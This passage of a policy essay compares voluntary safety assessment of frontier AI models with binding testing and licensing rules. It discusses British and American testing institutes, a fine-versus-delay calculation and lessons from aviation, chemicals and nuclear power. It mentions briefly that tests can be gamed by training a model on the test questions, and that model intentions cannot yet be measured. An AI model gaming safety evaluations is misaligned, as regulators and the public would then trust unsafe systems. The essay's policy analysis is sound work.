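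Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to establish. He proposes starting with tests by national institutes, then developing their network and agreeing on safeguards at international summits. Britain's planned "Manchester Compact" could contribute to that stage in 2027. Joint tests could resume much sooner because both governments have the staff and the companies have cooperated before, but Britain would need the White House to keep allowing them.

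## Voluntary assessment or binding rules: the arguments compared

Joint tests or an international inspectorate would change who assesses a model, but would not settle whether its developer may refuse. The disagreement on that question is not simply between companies and governments. Senior figures at Anthropic and Microsoft want compulsory testing, while British ministers and the Trump administration have defended voluntary arrangements.

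### The case for voluntary assessment

A law that requires every model to pass a safety test needs a reliable test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), from a British research organisation, drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations and concluded that existing tests could not show whether a model was safe in use. Products change after testing, and a developer can train a model on the test questions or choose tests that make it look safe. Testers also can't foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, whereas people who test a drug or a jet engine know fairly well how customers will use it. Two years later, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) still argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of testing. A compulsory test with these faults could give a dangerous model an official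 pass, which its developer might then cite in court.

The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless wants compulsory approval. It points out that drug companies help regulators decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. On this view, the power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to help develop good tests. That is plausible for hacking and biology, but less convincing for a model's intentions, which, as Cotra argued, researchers don't yet know how to measure. Some useful duties, such as reporting a break-in or giving a tester access, need no pass mark.

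Defenders of voluntary assessment also argue that rules go out of date quickly. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws industry by industry, and asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would stop a company from using a coding agent to improve its training software. Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI was more like the internet than a medicine and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit it (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan considered AISI's tests before release, followed by enforcement of existing laws, an appropriate starting position. When a committee member asked which British regulators could block a dangerous AI system in advance, Narayan named only a data law that limits automated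 decisions.

Lawmakers can make a statute less likely to go out of date by leaving out the details. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law on frontier AI that lets a well-resourced authority set the thresholds, tests and reporting formats. This gives officials more discretion, so companies may find it harder to predict what the law requires. Voluntary policies go out of date too, as Anthropic found with its capability thresholds.

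Companies may also share more when a finding carries no penalty. The Tony Blair Institute thinks AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. American aviation offers some support. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. Those pilots still fly under strict binding rules, so candour evidently depends on protecting the person who reports and is compatible with binding law. NASA can remove a pilot's name before passing a report on, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an anonymous report about a new model would be easy to trace. Separating the testing body from the regulator would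 therefore protect developers less well than it protects pilots.

The remaining argument is about expertise. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have enough skill and capacity. This is a good reason to use private auditors, but a weaker reason to let companies refuse them. Voluntary government tests need the same experts as compulsory ones, and a law can help pay for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year and suggested fees or levies on industry. AISI's £80 million is not far short of that, but the American centre's $10 million is well below it.

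### The case for binding rules

If only some companies accept testing, they spend money and time on it while their rivals sell sooner. Brundage and colleagues add that a less careful developer can make similar safety claims at lower expense, and that customers may be unable to tell the difference. Anthropic gave this kind of competition as its main reason for dropping its general promise to pause.

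Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can also encourage safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from the company that benefits most from the story. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed its own work. It postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. No law required either delay, and Anthropic decided how long each should last.

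Even Amodei doesn't think such examples are enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. If each of six developers independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to a given assessment, all six would agree only about 74% of the time. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler also rejects relying on the companies. On 8 December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an American law requiring safety tests of the most advanced models, saying that voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Support from large companies doesn't prove that a law would be good, however, given the risk of regulatory capture.

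National laws also have defectors, an objection raised by Reynolds, the British business secretary. A British statute would still leave fewer companies able to refuse, and an American one far fewer.

The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models. Metreweli, the head of MI6, justified testing before release by saying, "Released models cannot be recalled" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). This is a serious problem for Narayan's approach, which relies mostly on enforcement after release.

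Supporters of legislation also point out that a company or its host government can withdraw voluntary access, as happened to AISI in September 2026. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a British parliamentary committee had proposed a milder remedy two years earlier, asking the next government to name any developer that had refused access before release. Publicity may help, since Anthropic submitted a later model to AISI after the press reported that it had withheld Mythos 5.1. But the White House had meanwhile dropped its objection to British testing, which could explain the change just as well.

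Finally, a voluntary assessor cannot act on a bad result. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to testing a drug against standards that the manufacturer alone sets, with no regulator able to refuse approval. The comparison fits AISI better than it fits the American government, whose restrictions in June 2026 made two leading models unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The United States has no published standard for such decisions. Amodei's plan would let the government block a model but require a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A binding rule could therefore give American developers some protection from officials, though it would also burden them.

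### When a fine outweighs a delay

A binding rule changes a company's behaviour only if breaking it costs more than following it. Suppose, for illustration, that Heron's developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and expects 5% of it, or $2.5 billion, to come from Heron. If a compulsory assessment delayed the release by 30 days, it would put about $205 million of revenue at risk ($2.5 billion × 30/365).

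The company could skip the assessment and risk a fine. Let L be the cost of the delay, F the fine, and p the chance of having to pay it. Skipping the assessment saves L and costs p × F on average, so it loses the company money only if p is greater than L/F. The table compares California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, with the EU's maximum, 3% of turnover.

| Length of delay | Revenue at stake | Chance of a $1 million fine needed to outweigh it | Chance of a $1.5 billion fine needed to outweigh it |
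|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $48 million | Not even a certain fine would | Over 3% |
| 30 days | $205 million | Not even a certain fine would | Over 14% |
| 90 days | $616 million | Not even a certain fine would | Over 41% |

Heron would earn $1 million in about three and a half hours. The larger fine is a deterrent, but only if the company thinks the regulator is reasonably likely to impose it.

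The 14% would be the same for a company of any size, because a fine of 3% of turnover grows with the revenue at stake. But it would change with the share of revenue the company expects from the new model. If Heron were expected to bring in half of all revenue, a 30-day delay would put just over $2 billion at stake, more than even a certain fine of $1.5 billion. A developer that gets much of its revenue from its latest model might therefore ignore a fine that would deter Google, a weakness that an order to keep the model off the market doesn't have.

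Many customers would buy Heron a month later, which the calculation leaves out. If the company lost only a fifth of the sales for good, the delay would cost $41 million, and a 3% chance of the larger fine would be enough to outweigh it. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because running the model costs money. But a rival might use those 30 days to win customers permanently, and regulators often fine companies less than the maximum. A fine of $150 million, a tenth of the EU maximum in this example, would be less than the full 30 days of lost sales even if it were certain.

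A company that skips the assessment also risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and lost government contracts. For a company with large public customers, these risks could easily matter more than a $1 million fine. They might also persuade it to accept a voluntary assessment, which is one reason voluntary arrangements work as well as they do.

### Evidence from aviation, chemicals and nuclear power

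Other industries have tried both self-regulation and laws that leave much of the checking to companies, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing could not sell the aircraft without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to the company, according to the US transportation department's inspector general. Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work that year, and 39% of those who responded reported possible "undue pressure", a congressional investigation later found. Boeing made some of the flight-control software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful it had become. That software contributed to both of the aircraft's fatal crashes.

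This was a licensing system whose regulator could refuse approval. The crashes are therefore evidence against leaving the checks to the manufacturer, and they count against weak binding rules as much as voluntary ones. The comparison with AI is close in that existing AI laws also leave the first assessment to the developer, and AI developers also change their products after testing. It is weaker on standards, because aviation had detailed safety requirements built up over decades, whereas a frontier developer largely sets its own.

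Boeing's settlement also shows that a fine can be a small part of what a company pays. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The criminal fine was about $244 million, and the rest was compensation for airlines and the families of those who died.

The chemical industry provides a better test of voluntary promises. American manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for years the programme had no compulsory outside audits. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran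 and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that the programme cut accidents by about 69%, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. Companies chose whether to join, so both estimates depend on statistical corrections for differences between members and non-members. One plausible reason for the different results is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

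If that is right, voluntary assessment of AI should work best for faults that hurt the developer or its customers. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that could have let an attacker take over ChatGPT Agent. A company has less to gain from spending months on the risk that a stranger will use its model to make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers. Legal liability would give it more reason to address that risk, but no company could pay for the damage from the worst catastrophes.

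Nuclear power is the most encouraging example of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant about every two years with teams that include staff from other plants. It scores each plant from 1 to 5 and shares the scores with the industry's chief executives. A poor score can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits this peer pressure with improving safety. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

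But peer review did not always work without a regulator's power to close a plant. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years. After the order, the institute sent the company's board a severe report, and the company's top executives left.

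AI developers share some of the conditions that helped the nuclear operators. There are few developers, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all. But American power companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so an operator that told its peers about a safety problem didn't risk losing customers to them. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and have good reason to hide how their best models work.

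Some industry leaders want such an institution. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. That authority is private, but most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to it. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees it. A close copy for AI would therefore need legal backing. A body that developers could leave whenever they liked would be more like the early Responsible Care programme.

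### Between voluntary assessment and licensing

Several proposals try to keep the flexibility of voluntary assessment without relying on it permanently. One treats it as a trial stage for law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* accepts voluntary standards as a starting point but warns against "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Belfield describes a gradual path in which developers first share the results of their own tests, then independent bodies test the models, and eventually regulators decide whether to authorise a release.

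There is some evidence that this can happen. The EU and California turned the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul into legal duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's debate, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The federal trial has run since the White House pledges of 2023, which had no end date, and has not produced a law.

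A trial of voluntary assessment needs an end date and published results. Officials could report how many models reached testers at least 20 working days before release, how often developers fixed the faults that testers found, and how often they released a model against advice. If the figures were poor, Congress or Parliament would know which duty to impose.

Politics may keep assessment voluntary. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to work on AI, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that they would need enough votes to override a presidential veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the threat of a veto creates an opportunity for light-touch rules.

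A second proposal would require developers to give assessors access, but not to obtain a licence before releasing a model. The EU has partly adopted this approach, since its AI Office can demand access but does not approve models in advance. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A duty of access would stop a company within the law's reach from shutting testers out. It would also suit the present state of the science better than a pass mark, because it doesn't depend on agreement about how much danger is acceptable.

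Compulsory testing without the power to block a release is weak when testers run late or find something alarming. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require evaluation by the US testing centre, but the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity. On its present budget, the centre might miss many deadlines. The institute adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government might complete assessments faster by doing them itself than by building a new industry of private assessors.

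AISI's findings have led companies to repair their safeguards even though it cannot block a release, so the Ada Lovelace Institute overstates its case when it calls evaluation "meaningless" without that power. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, because developers cannot take them back once they are released. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safeguards for irreversible releases separately from its other concerns. A law could make the same distinction by requiring developers to give assessors access to most models and to get advance approval only for irreversible releases.

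The third proposal would offer legal protection in return for openness. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided auditors follow established practices. They want injured people to still be able to get compensation under these protections. They also suggest an audit could help a company show in court that it had taken reasonable care.

Full immunity for any company that passed an audit would be much riskier. It would remove the fear of lawsuits, one of the few pressures on developers that doesn't depend on a regulator, and it would reward companies for finding the most lenient auditor. Similar immunity for Boeing could have made it harder for victims' families to get compensation after the 737 MAX crashes, since the plane had passed its official checks.

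American environmental law offers a more careful bargain. A company that discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid most or all of the punitive part of a fine. The Environmental Protection Agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rule, and violations that cause serious harm don't qualify. Under similar terms, Heron's developer could avoid most of a $1.5 billion fine by admitting it had skipped an assessment, but it might still have to give up what it earned by releasing the model 30 days early.
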